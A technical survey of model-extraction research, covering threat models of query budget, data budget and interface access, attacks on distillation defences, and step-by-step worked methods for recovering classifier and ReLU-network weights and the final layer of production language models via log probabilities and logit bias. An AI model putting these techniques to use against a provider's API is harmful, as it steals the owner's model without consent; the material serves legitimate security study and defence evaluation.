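# Threat models for model extraction: how query budget, data budget and interface access change verdicts on defences

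## What a threat model specifies: queries, data and interface

Model extraction is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can send it inputs and read its answers but cannot see inside it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others create the opportunity by keeping models on their own servers and selling access through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee per query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, note that such an interface offers some inherent protection, because the architecture and parameters stay with the provider. But every answer carries a little information about the model, and a customer who collects enough answers can train their own model on them.

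Researchers have studied the attack since 2016 and have proposed many defences, including distorting the answers, shortening them, watching for suspicious customers, and marking the output so that the owner can recognise a copy. Whether any of these works depends on assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model states those assumptions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences against a different attack on machine learning, treats the threat model as part of the defence because a security claim without one is often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. For example, if a provider claims only that its model "resists copying", it can dismiss any successful copy as the work of an unrealistically strong attacker. But read literally, the claim covers every attacker, so imagining one with unlimited queries is enough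 to refute it.

### How extraction works

In this report, the target model is the provider's model and the student is the attacker's copy. The attacker gathers inputs (photographs for an image classifier, prompts for a language model), sends them to the target model, stores each answer with its input, and trains the student to give the same answers. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) explain in *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’: Ask ‘Why?’* that this ought to work because the provider got the target model by running a learning algorithm, so somebody else should be able to get a reasonable model the same way. The attacker doesn't have to label the training data, which is usually expensive. But each label takes one query, and queries cost money and may attract attention, so a sensible attacker tries to learn as much as possible from each.

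How much a student model can learn from an answer depends on the answer's form. A classifier may return a hard label, such as "cat", or confidence scores for every class, such as 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for fox and 0.1 for dog. The student also learns from the scores that this particular cat looks rather like a fox. A language model returns text, and some also return a reasoning trace, the intermediate text they write before the final answer. A student can learn from the trace how to break a problem into steps. Distillation means training a student on a stronger model's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run. An extraction attack uses the same technique without the agreement of the target model's owner.

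### What the attacker wants

"Copying" covers several goals. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks them by difficulty. Here, f is the target model and g is the student.

The most demanding goal is exact extraction, a student with the same architecture and parameters as the target model. Nobody can achieve this from answers alone for the common type of network built from ReLU units (which pass positive signals on and block negative ones). Multiplying all the weights going into one unit by a positive number c and dividing the weights coming out of it by c leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell the two versions apart by querying them. The most an attacker can hope for is functional equivalence, where g(x) = f(x) for every possible input x. For fidelity, the attacker maximises the probability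 that g(x) and f(x) agree over a chosen range of inputs. For capability, which Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy, the attacker instead maximises the probability that g(x) is the correct answer, whether or not it matches f(x).

Fidelity and capability differ when the target model is imperfect, because a high-fidelity copy reproduces the target's mistakes while a capable one avoids them. Jagielski and Papernot connect the choice between them to the attacker's motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for the API wants capability. An attacker doing reconnaissance, who plans to test a further attack on the copy before trying it on the original, wants fidelity.

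A defence can defeat one of these goals and leave the other untouched, as experiments by Jagielski and colleagues show. For small two-layer networks, they built an attack that computes the weights directly from the target's raw numerical outputs, without training. On networks of 12,500 to 50,000 parameters, it produced copies that agreed with the target on every one of 10,000 test images, using roughly 150,000 to 600,000 queries. Ordinary query-and-train extraction cannot match the target this closely. In a separate experiment, students trained with the target's own data and the same random seeds agreed with it on only 93.7% of test images, because of small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. But the weight-recovery attack fails completely if the provider returns scores for only some of the classes.

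Returning only a classifier's five highest scores, instead of all of them, hardly hinders extraction. Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on a billion Instagram images, using about 130,000 images from the public ImageNet collection as queries. They measured how often the right class was among the student model's first five guesses. For their larger student, the rate was 83.50% when it was trained on ImageNet's own labels, 84.81% with the target's full scores, and 85.00% with only the target's five highest scores.

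A further, economic goal is a student that costs less than building the model alone. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that capability-driven extraction succeeds only if it meets this test. The paper models the developer's cost as n × (l + c), where n is the number of training examples, l the price of labelling one and c the price of collecting one. The attacker's cost has the same form, with the attacker's own numbers, and must be lower. The paper's worked example is CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, which a developer could have labelled for about $2,400. One published attack needs no real images but makes 20 million queries, so it saves money only if a query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already holds 3,000 suitable images and sends only those breaks even at $0.80 a query. At $0.001 a query, the first attacker would pay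 $20,000 and the second $3.

### Queries, data and interface

These examples vary several of the attacker's resources at once. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) proposes separating them by writing a threat model as a tuple (Q, D, P) of query budget, data budget and interface profile. The paper is about language models, in particular defences that alter a model's outputs so that a student trained on them performs worse, but the three entries apply equally well to classifiers.

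Q is the total number of API calls the attacker can make. It depends on money, rate limits, account monitoring and the attacker's skill at getting round the last two. D is the number of distinct suitable inputs the attacker has available to send. It depends on the labour of finding or writing them, and good prompts for a specialised skill are hard to produce in bulk. The two budgets have different constraints, so there is no reason for them to be equal. Libon and colleagues found, however, that evaluations of output-altering defences nearly always make them equal by default, because the experimenter takes a benchmark dataset, sends each prompt once and trains on the responses.

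When Q is larger than D, the attacker can send the same input more than once. Repeating a query wastes money if the target is a classifier that always gives the same answer. But a language model's output is partly random, so a second call can return a different and better answer, and the attacker can use the extra queries on the prompts where the first answer was wrong.

When Q is smaller than D, the attacker has to choose which inputs to send but can still train on the rest. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their attacker held 73,257 unlabelled images and could query only 250 of them. A student trained on those 250 answers alone reached 79.25% accuracy. A second student also trained on the remaining images, by guessing their labels and learning from the guesses, and reached 95.82%, compared with the target model's 97.36%. It also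 beat a student trained on 4,000 answers without the unlabelled images, which reached 94.25%. A provider testing a 250-query cap would therefore judge it very effective or almost useless, depending on the value of D in the test.

Unlike Q and D, which are numbers, P is a description. Libon and colleagues divide this description into three stages that follow a query from the attacker to the target model and back.

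- **Input channels** are the things the API accepts. The prompt is the minimum. An API may also take a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation), sampling parameters such as the temperature, which sets how random the choice of words is, earlier turns of a conversation, or a prefill, meaning that the caller fixes the first words of the model's answer.
- **Provider-side processing** is whatever happens to the answer before it leaves the provider: safety and copyright filters, cuts to long answers, the replacement of a reasoning trace by a summary.
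- **Output channels** are the things the API returns. Besides text these can include log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a record of the model's calls to outside tools. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels: the top label, the top label with its score, the k highest scores, all the scores, and the raw numbers from which the network computes the scores.

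P does not depend on the provider's reasons. If a company summarises reasoning traces to make its service faster, the attacker loses the same information as if the aim had been protection. P also goes out of date. Anthropic's earlier Claude models accepted a prefill, but the company withdrew the option from Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, while DeepSeek's API still offered it in 2026. Such small details matter because, in Libon and colleagues' experiments, a one-word prefill neutralised most of a defence's effect.

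The framework counts only queries and inputs against the attacker's budget. Work on the attacker's own computers, including filtering and cleaning the answers and training and retraining the student, does not count. Libon and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the provider controls access to the API but not the attacker's hardware. An attacker who deletes obviously bad answers is therefore still within the original threat model, and a defence that depends on the attacker keeping those answers has failed under that model.

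The rule is a simplification that errs towards caution, because training costs do matter to an attacker who wants a cheap model. It also needs a limit, because an attacker could clean the answers with a second strong language model, and some of the student's ability might then come from that model. When Libon and colleagues tried cleaning answers with an outside model, they let it delete tokens but not add any.

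The tuple omits the attacker's goal and the student model the attacker starts with. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and counted knowledge of the target's architecture and access to pre-trained models among the factors that affect an attack's strength. They often could not tell whether a student had started from a pre-trained model, and only a small fraction of the papers defined a threat model explicitly. Any comparison by (Q, D, P) therefore has to hold the goal and the starting student fixed.

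### When one verdict settles another

With those held fixed, some verdicts carry over from one attacker to another without a new experiment. One attacker is at least as strong as another if they can make at least as many queries, hold at least the same suitable inputs, and can do and see everything through their interface that the other can. The stronger attacker can behave like the weaker one by not using the extra queries, inputs or access. So a defence that stops the stronger attacker also stops the weaker one, and an attack that succeeds for the weaker attacker also succeeds for the stronger one.

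If a threat model doesn't limit local computation, one interface is at least as useful to an attacker as another when the attacker can compute the second's outputs from the first's. For example, an attacker who receives confidence scores can recover the hard label by picking the class with the highest score, so scores are at least as useful as labels. But many pairs of interfaces can't be ranked this way. One API might accept a prefill and return only text, while another refuses the prefill and returns log probabilities, and an attacker with access to only one can't reproduce what the other offers.

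Here are three invented attackers who want to copy the same language model:

| Attacker | Query budget Q | Data budget D | Interface profile P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 5,000 | prompt in, text out |
| B | 20,000 | 5,000 | prompt in, text out |
| C | 5,000 | 5,000 | prompt and prefill in, text out |

All three attackers hold the same 5,000 prompts. B and C are each at least as strong as A, so a defence that stops either of them also stops A. B and C can't be ranked against each other, because B has more queries and C has the prefill. Suppose one research group reports that its defence withstood B, and another that its defence withstood C. Both defences stop A, but the results don't show which defence is better, however precise the figures are. To find out, someone would have to test both against the same attacker. The obvious choice is one with 20,000 queries and the prefill, who is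 at least as strong as both B and C.

Oliynyk and colleagues similarly hold that two attacks can in principle be compared meaningfully only if both assume the same knowledge. An attack that requires little knowledge is the greater threat, because it also works against a better-protected API. For testing a defence, they prefer attacks that assume a lot of knowledge, because these come closer to the worst case.

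### Passive and adaptive attackers

One successful copy proves that B can win, but one failed attempt doesn't prove that a defence stops B, because B may have had a better way to use the same queries. A passive attacker trains on the answers as received. An adaptive attacker knows or suspects that a defence is in place and changes method in response, possibly without making any extra queries.

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction mathematically. Its passive student gives all the collected answers equal weight in training. Its adaptive student weights an answer y to a prompt x in proportion to exp(η · v(x, y)), where v(x, y) estimates how much training on that answer would improve the student at the task, and η sets how strongly the student favours useful answers. At η = 0 all the weights are equal and the student is passive. With the same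 Q, D and P, the adaptive student's accuracy was roughly 50% higher than the passive student's against the best defences tested, on two sets of mathematics problems. Allouah and colleagues regard their figure for what leaks through the defences as a lower bound, because a more elaborate attacker could also reweight.

Researchers studying adversarial examples learned this from defences that failed. An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers commonly find the changes by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to follow. The standard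 attack failed against them, but the classifiers were hardly more robust than before, and attacks designed for this kind of obstacle succeeded. Later designers tried to test their defences against adaptive attackers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took thirteen of these later defences and circumvented all of them. They found that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen, and concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. Researchers have continued to propose defences and break them since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists one method that works in practice, training the classifier on adversarial examples, but notes that, among other weaknesses, its protection does not transfer from one threat model to another.

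Research on distillation defences is at an earlier stage. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) says that existing studies still largely assume a naive student. It tests its own defence, which disturbs the style of the target's answers, against an attacker who runs the answers through an automatic paraphraser before training the student. The student stayed weak, but this result shows only that the defence withstands that paraphraser. The same study also simulates a stronger adversary, who uses a language model to rewrite the answers.

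### What "effective" can mean

Even when the attacker is fully specified, people who call a defence effective may mean different things. The strongest meaning is that it prevents copying. This is impossible against an unlimited attacker if the model gives honest answers, because, as Shafran and colleagues point out, an attacker with unlimited queries could eventually try every possible input. A provider can always prevent copying by returning nonsense, so a claim of prevention also needs a measurement of how much the defence worsens the service for legitimate customers. Allouah and colleagues want the quality of the released answers and the cost of generating them reported alongside the student's accuracy.

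In a more modest sense, a defence works if it makes copying the target more expensive than training a model without its help, even if the student turns out excellent. Libon and colleagues recommend choosing Q and D by what an attacker could afford relative to the next-best option, not by the size of a benchmark. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a defence of this kind, which makes the customer's computer do work to get answers but leaves their accuracy unchanged.

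Detection is a third aim. The provider looks for customers whose queries resemble an extraction attempt. To do this it has to store something about each customer, which can become a burden for a large service. The attacker must then train a good student using queries that also pass as ordinary use. An attacker might spread the queries over many accounts, and a threat model for a detector should specify whether that is allowed.

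Finally, the owner may settle for proving afterwards that the model was copied. A watermark, a statistical pattern hidden in the target model's outputs, may reappear in a student trained on them. The owner can also record the original training process and use the record to support a claim of ownership. These measures do not prevent copying, so a test that reports only the student's accuracy will show no benefit from them. They also require at least partial access to the suspect model, which a thief who keeps the student on private servers has no reason to grant.

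## Removing confidence scores from prediction APIs

An obvious way to make a classifier harder to copy is to return only the class, without confidence scores. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) examined five services that trained models on customers' uploaded data: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO. All but PredictionIO returned scores along with the class. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people for predictions from their models, so copying a model could reduce its owner's income.

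The researchers attacked two of the live services, using models in their own accounts as targets. They copied two Amazon models, a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds and an income predictor with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. These attacks cost 7 and 15 cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 a prediction. They also copied a BigML credit-rating model with 1,150 queries in under eleven minutes. Each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested.

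### Solving for the weights

Amazon's models were logistic regressions, which are among the simplest and most popular classifiers. A logistic regression with two classes takes d numbers that describe the input, known as features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant b. It then turns this sum, w·x + b, into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Rearranging gives:

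log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the API returned p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and b. Each score gives one linear equation in these unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for them if the equations are linearly independent.

Suppose the target model has two features, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and receives about 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Putting these into log(p / (1 − p)) gives 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first number is b. Subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

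Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on two-class models trained on several public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities differed from the targets' by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, so a larger training set doesn't make a model harder to copy. The attacker needs no real data, because made-up inputs give equally good equations. The attack therefore works with a tiny Q and any D, as long as the interface returns precise scores.

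With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker fits the weights numerically. This took 260 queries on average. For small neural networks with 20 hidden neurons (the units between input and output), copies made with an average of 5,410 queries agreed with the target more than 99.9% of the time.

Extracting a decision tree, the kind of model that BigML sold, requires a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to the input ("is income above 40,000?") until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, and every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same class and score. The attacker has no equation to solve, but can use the score to identify the leaf. Changing one feature at a time and noting where the score changes reveals the thresholds in the tests.

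BigML's interface made the attack easier by accepting inputs with blank features and answering from the last node the input reached. For a 318-leaf tree built on tax data, leaving features blank cut the number of queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609. A provider could refuse incomplete inputs without changing the confidence scores.

### Rounding the scores

A provider whose customers need scores could round them instead of removing them. In the worked example, scores rounded to two decimals (0.62, 0.92 and 0.38) give w = (1.95, −0.98) and b = 0.49. These weights are slightly wrong, but the resulting line between the two classes is almost exactly right. Scores rounded to one decimal give w = (1.79, −0.81) and b = 0.41, a noticeably worse model but still a usable one after three queries.

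Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern for multiclass logistic regressions. Rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals had no effect on the attack, and BigML was already rounding to five. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but the copies were still far more accurate than those made from labels alone.

Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding, because it can give different leaves the same confidence score, which the attack uses to tell them apart. Rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack on most of the classification trees, but two remained vulnerable until the scores had only two decimals. Trees that predict a number, such as a price, got no protection, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf. Whether rounding to three decimals is an effective defence therefore depends on the type of model behind the API.

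### What a hard label leaves

Without confidence scores, each query reveals only whether w·x + b is above zero, which gives the attacker one bit instead of an equation. The attacker can still search for the decision boundary, the set of inputs where w·x + b is exactly zero and the label flips.

In the same example, the input (0, 0) gets a positive label and (−1, 0) a negative one, so the boundary crosses the line between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the crossing down to about a millionth of the original distance, at (−0.25, 0). A second search, between (0, 0) and (0, 1), finds a crossing at (0, 0.5). Now there are two equations:

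−0.25 · w₁ + b = 0 and 0.5 · w₂ + b = 0

These give w₁ = 4b and w₂ = −2b, and b must be positive because the label at (0, 0) is positive. The attacker can't find the value of b from labels, because multiplying the weights and b by the same positive number never changes the sign of the sum. For example, the true model, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, gives the same label for every input as a model with w = (20, −10) and b = 5. Their scores differ: at (0, 0) the first model returns 0.622 and the second 0.993. The copy is therefore as good as the original for a customer who only wants classes, but its confidence scores are unreliable.

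This example took about 40 queries instead of three. Lowd and Meek published the boundary search in 2005. When Tramèr and colleagues tried it on their two-class models, it needed 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker queries some random inputs, trains a student on the labels, queries the inputs about which the student is least certain, and trains again. Adaptive retraining needed 827 queries to produce a student that agreed with the target on over 99% of inputs.

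The boundary search doesn't apply to models with more classes, so the label-only figures in the lower two rows come from retraining. All query counts are averages, and the costs are based on Amazon's 2016 price.

| Target model | With scores | With hard labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries ($0.004), full agreement | 827 queries ($0.08), over 99% agreement |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries ($0.03), full agreement | 26,000 queries ($2.60), over 99.9% agreement |
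| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 queries ($0.54), over 99.9% agreement | 108,200 queries ($10.82), 99.16% agreement |

The attacks needed so few queries to begin with that a hundredfold increase still leaves the total small. The defence would deter these attackers only if the provider also capped or noticed the extra queries. For the neural networks, however, Tramèr and colleagues thought it unclear whether an attacker would save money compared with paying for predictions. They didn't test label-only attacks on decision trees, so their results don't show whether withholding scores protects those models.

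The effect of removing confidence scores also depends on what inputs the API accepts. Some services convert categories, such as a person's occupation, into numbers before the model sees them. The attacker then can't move gradually along a line through the model's features, so the boundary search fails. Adaptive retraining did about as well as before.

### Why critical points reveal weights

The attacks in the table only trained approximations of the small networks. Recovering a neural network's weights, and thus a functionally equivalent copy, takes a different kind of attack, which exploits the ReLU unit. A ReLU neuron computes a sum w·x + b, like the one in a logistic regression, and passes it on if it is positive or outputs zero otherwise. An input at which the sum is exactly zero is a critical point, where a small step to one side switches the neuron on and a small step to the other side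 leaves it off.

The network's output changes linearly with its input as long as no neuron switches. At a critical point, where one neuron switches, the slope jumps. The other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides, so the jump is due entirely to that neuron.

Suppose a neuron has the weights from the earlier example, (2, −1) with b = 0.5, and the network multiplies its output by 3 before adding it to the rest. The attacker finds the critical point (−0.25, 0) and measures the slope of the network's output on either side of it. The slope jumps by 2 × 3 = 6 in the direction of the first feature and by 1 × 3 = 3 in the direction of the second. The attacker doesn't know the factor of 3, but it cancels out of the ratio, so the first weight must be twice the size of the second. To compare their signs, the attacker moves along both features at once. The slope jumps by 3, whereas weights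 with the same sign would make it jump by 9, so the signs are opposite. The constant b then follows from the fact that the sum is zero at the critical point. The attacker needs a few more queries to find out on which side of the critical point the neuron is active.

Milli and colleagues had described this idea for networks with one hidden layer, but Jagielski and Papernot explain that the earlier method assumed exact arithmetic and failed with the small rounding errors of real computers. Jagielski and colleagues made the idea work in their weight-recovery attack, which copied their smaller networks perfectly.

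The attack finds critical points by searching along a random straight line through input space. If the output bends exactly once between two points on the line, the attacker can measure the slope at each end, extend the two segments, and calculate where they meet. One more query checks the result. This saves most of the queries that repeatedly halving the interval would need.

On a network with 100,000 parameters, the attack took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the target on two of 10,000 test images. Roughly one slope measurement in 10,000 was wrong, and these errors added up in larger networks. Jagielski and colleagues used ordinary training to repair them and reached 99.31% agreement on a network with 400,000 parameters.

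As with logistic regression, the attacker needs no suitable data, because the queries are arbitrary points. Networks of the same size were equally easy to copy whether they classified digits or photographs.

### Deeper networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the attack to networks with several hidden layers. The paper treats the weights as a cipher's secret key, and the queries as messages that a codebreaker chooses to work out the key. Carlini and his colleagues thought it would be surprising if neural networks withstood this kind of attack, since networks, unlike ciphers, are not designed to.

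In a deeper network, a critical point may belong to a neuron in any layer, and the attacker can't see which. The attacker therefore runs the first-layer calculation on many critical points. If two yield the same weights, they belong to the same neuron in the first layer. Points from deeper layers yield results that match nothing else, and the attacker discards them. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its outputs without further queries and repeat the procedure on the second. Errors grow quickly from layer to layer. An error of one part in a million in the first layer becomes one part in ten thousand in the second, which can be enough to ruin the third. The attack therefore refines each layer before moving on.

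Carlini and colleagues copied a network with 100,480 parameters and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The attack took about three million queries and less than an hour. On any input in the tested range, the copy's output was within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the target's. The deeper networks they copied were much smaller. One with two hidden layers and 4,020 parameters took about 370,000 queries, and the deepest, with three hidden layers, had only 1,110 parameters.

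The obstacle was computing time. Finding the side of its critical points on which each neuron is active generally meant trying combinations for a whole layer, and the number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 combinations, too many for any computer to try. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023) avoided this search with a method that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size. They applied it to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters, where the new technique took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

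### Neural networks behind hard labels

All of these attacks measure slopes, which hard labels don't provide. Jagielski et al. and Carlini et al. both wrote that returning only the label would break their attacks. They were right about their own attacks, but this didn't show that the defence would hold against an attack designed to work from labels.

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) extracts a network using only its labels. It keeps the assumptions of the 2020 attack except for access to raw outputs, and considers networks with a single output number, where the label shows only whether that number is above zero. The attack searches for the decision boundary. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network behaves like one linear formula, so a small piece of its boundary is flat. By tracing that piece, the attacker learns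 the formula up to a positive scale factor, as with a logistic regression. Other pieces of the boundary, where different neurons are on, have different formulas. For a network with n neurons, n + 1 well-chosen combinations of on and off are enough to work out every weight. The copy's output is the target's multiplied by an unknown positive constant, so the two agree on every label.

Chen and colleagues report copying networks of up to 100,000 parameters within several hours on a single processor core. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to copy, because the cost depends mainly on the number of neurons. By their own analysis, the number of queries grows in proportion to 2^n, and the computing time faster still. For ten neurons in one hidden layer, their formula for the computing time gives about 10^34 steps. A network that reads small colour photographs has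 3,072 inputs and so gains over 3,000 parameters with each neuron in its first layer, which means that it can have a great many parameters and very few neurons. (*Beyond Scalar Probes*, a later paper, credits the attack with needing only polynomially many queries, but this doesn't match the original analysis.)

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) then presented a hard-label attack, which their title describes as running in polynomial time. It relies on dual points, inputs that lie on the decision boundary and are critical points of some neuron. At a dual point, two flat pieces of the boundary meet at an angle, and the attacker can use the bend to learn about the neuron's weights, much as they could use the jump in slope when they could see the outputs.

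*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputes that the attack always runs in polynomial time. A neuron that is on for almost every input leaves almost no bends to find, so one such neuron can block the extraction. The problem gets worse in deeper networks.

Work in 2026 has mostly made the attack faster and more reliable. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slow step that sorts dual points by neuron, and reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude. It also extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small example of the convolutional networks common in image recognition. *Normal Alignment* (2026) improves the step that determines on which side each neuron is active, and claims to do this exactly and in polynomial time.

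### How much protection remains

These attacks show that exact extraction is possible with hard labels, but not that it would be possible against a typical commercial classifier, because their threat model gives the attacker several things that a commercial API might not.

Chen and colleagues assume the attacker can send any real numbers as input. But an API that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 brightness levels per pixel. A search that varies one pixel therefore has to stop after eight halvings, when it may still be far from the exact boundary.

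The attacks also rely on precise arithmetic. They assume that the target computes with 64-bit numbers, while many networks use 16 bits to save time and memory. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) gives this as one reason the existing query-based attacks don't apply to the convolutional networks it studies. The other reasons are that those networks are larger and that their layers don't steadily narrow from input to output, unlike those of most networks researchers have extracted.

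The attacker also has to know the architecture, meaning the number of layers and neurons. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) attempts to remove this requirement.

The photograph classifiers that Jagielski and colleagues trained as targets were too inaccurate to have much commercial value. They were right only 34.2% of the time at about 98,000 parameters and 45.9% at 1.6 million, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The plain fully connected design that makes these networks easy to extract is also part of the reason they perform badly.

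Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks are hard to copy exactly, even when the attacker sees their full outputs. Their example is a network that outputs zero everywhere except inside one small box in the input space. A query that misses the box rules out only one of its possible positions. If the box depends on k features with 256 levels each, the attacker may need 256^k queries to find it. This result has little bearing on an attacker who would accept a copy that is wrong inside the box.

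Withholding scores therefore protects most against exact extraction, the most demanding goal. An attacker who wants only the model's capability can ignore its weights and train a student model on the labels, without special inputs or 64-bit arithmetic. An attacker doing reconnaissance loses little from the missing scores if exact extraction succeeds, because a copy that differs from the target only by a positive constant factor has the same decision boundary and therefore the same weak points.

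Removing confidence scores also makes an API less useful to honest customers. A hospital might use a classifier's scores to decide which scans a doctor should recheck, which it can't do with labels alone. Language-model providers face a similar choice over log probabilities. Rounding the scores is a compromise, but it can't protect a model better than removing them, because rounded scores still reveal the label. The same limit applies to falsifying the scores but leaving the top class unchanged. To protect the model further, the provider has to return some wrong labels or restrict who can send queries, and how many.

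## Log probabilities and logit bias in language-model APIs

The weight-recovery attacks described so far don't work on commercial language models. They need inputs that can be adjusted in tiny steps, but a prompt consists of whole tokens. Language models are also far larger than the networks those attacks have copied, and contain kinds of layers the attacks can't handle. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked the last layer instead of starting from the first, and recovered all of it from two OpenAI models for under $20. Their attack depended on two API options, log probabilities and logit bias.

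### The two options

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit z. It then turns the logits into probabilities. For a vocabulary of l tokens, the log probability of token i is:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₗ)

Suppose a model's vocabulary has only four tokens, "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird", and after some prompt their logits are 1, 2, 3 and 0. Their probabilities are then 8.7%, 23.7%, 64.4% and 3.2%, and their log probabilities are −2.44, −1.44, −0.44 and −3.44. Each log probability is the token's logit minus 3.44, which is the natural logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all four logits. Because the same number is subtracted from every logit, the differences between the log probabilities are the same as the differences between the logits.

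Developers use log probabilities to judge how confident a model is in an answer. Logit bias lets them add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the model computes the probabilities. A large negative bias bans a token, and a large positive one forces the model to use it. OpenAI allowed values from −100 to 100 on up to 300 tokens per query.

### Why the answers reveal the last layer

The last layer is a matrix W with one row per token. The rest of the network turns the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. The last layer then computes the logits as z = W·h. The hidden dimension d is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A list of 32,000 logits therefore contains at most a few thousand independent numbers.

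In the four-token model, let d be 2. The attacker sends three prompts and sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third answer is the second minus the first. Any further answer would also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that d = 2.

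In general, the attacker places n answers side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = W·H, where H contains the n hidden states. The rank of Q, the number of independent columns, can't exceed d, and it reaches d once the attacker has sent enough varied prompts. (This assumes that W itself has rank d, which in practice it nearly always does.)

Because of rounding errors in a real model, no answer is an exact combination of the others, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, which writes Q as U·Σ·Vᵀ. The singular values in Σ measure how much of the data lies along each independent direction, and they drop sharply after about d directions. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models and found the dimension to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, because at its normal precision the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

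The decomposition also yields the layer, up to an unknown d × d matrix G, because the product U·Σ, cut to d columns, equals W·G. In the toy example, the attacker can take the first two answers as an estimate of W, which gives the rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (0, 5). These numbers are wrong, but the relations between tokens are right. The row for "fish" is still the sum of those for "cat" and "dog", and the row for "bird" is still twice "cat" minus "dog".

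An attacker could not recover W exactly with any number of queries, because the earlier layers could use different coordinates for h and a W adjusted to match would give the same answers. ReLU networks can't be recovered exactly for much the same reason.

### Working with fewer outputs

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and an attacker could use logit bias to choose which tokens were among those five.

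Suppose the toy API returns only the top two tokens. After prompt 1, these are "fish" and "dog". To measure "bird", the attacker gives it a bias of 10, and the API returns −0.001 for "bird" and −7.001 for "fish". "Bird" is 7 ahead with the bias, so it is 3 behind "fish" without it, which matches the table.

With five log probabilities per answer, each query measures four tokens against one reference token, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who only wants the hidden dimension d can skip most of these queries, because measuring slightly more than d tokens is enough. The attacker can also use logit bias to make the model repeat one token many times. Each repetition lengthens the prompt and comes with its own log probabilities, so one query returns measurements for several prompts.

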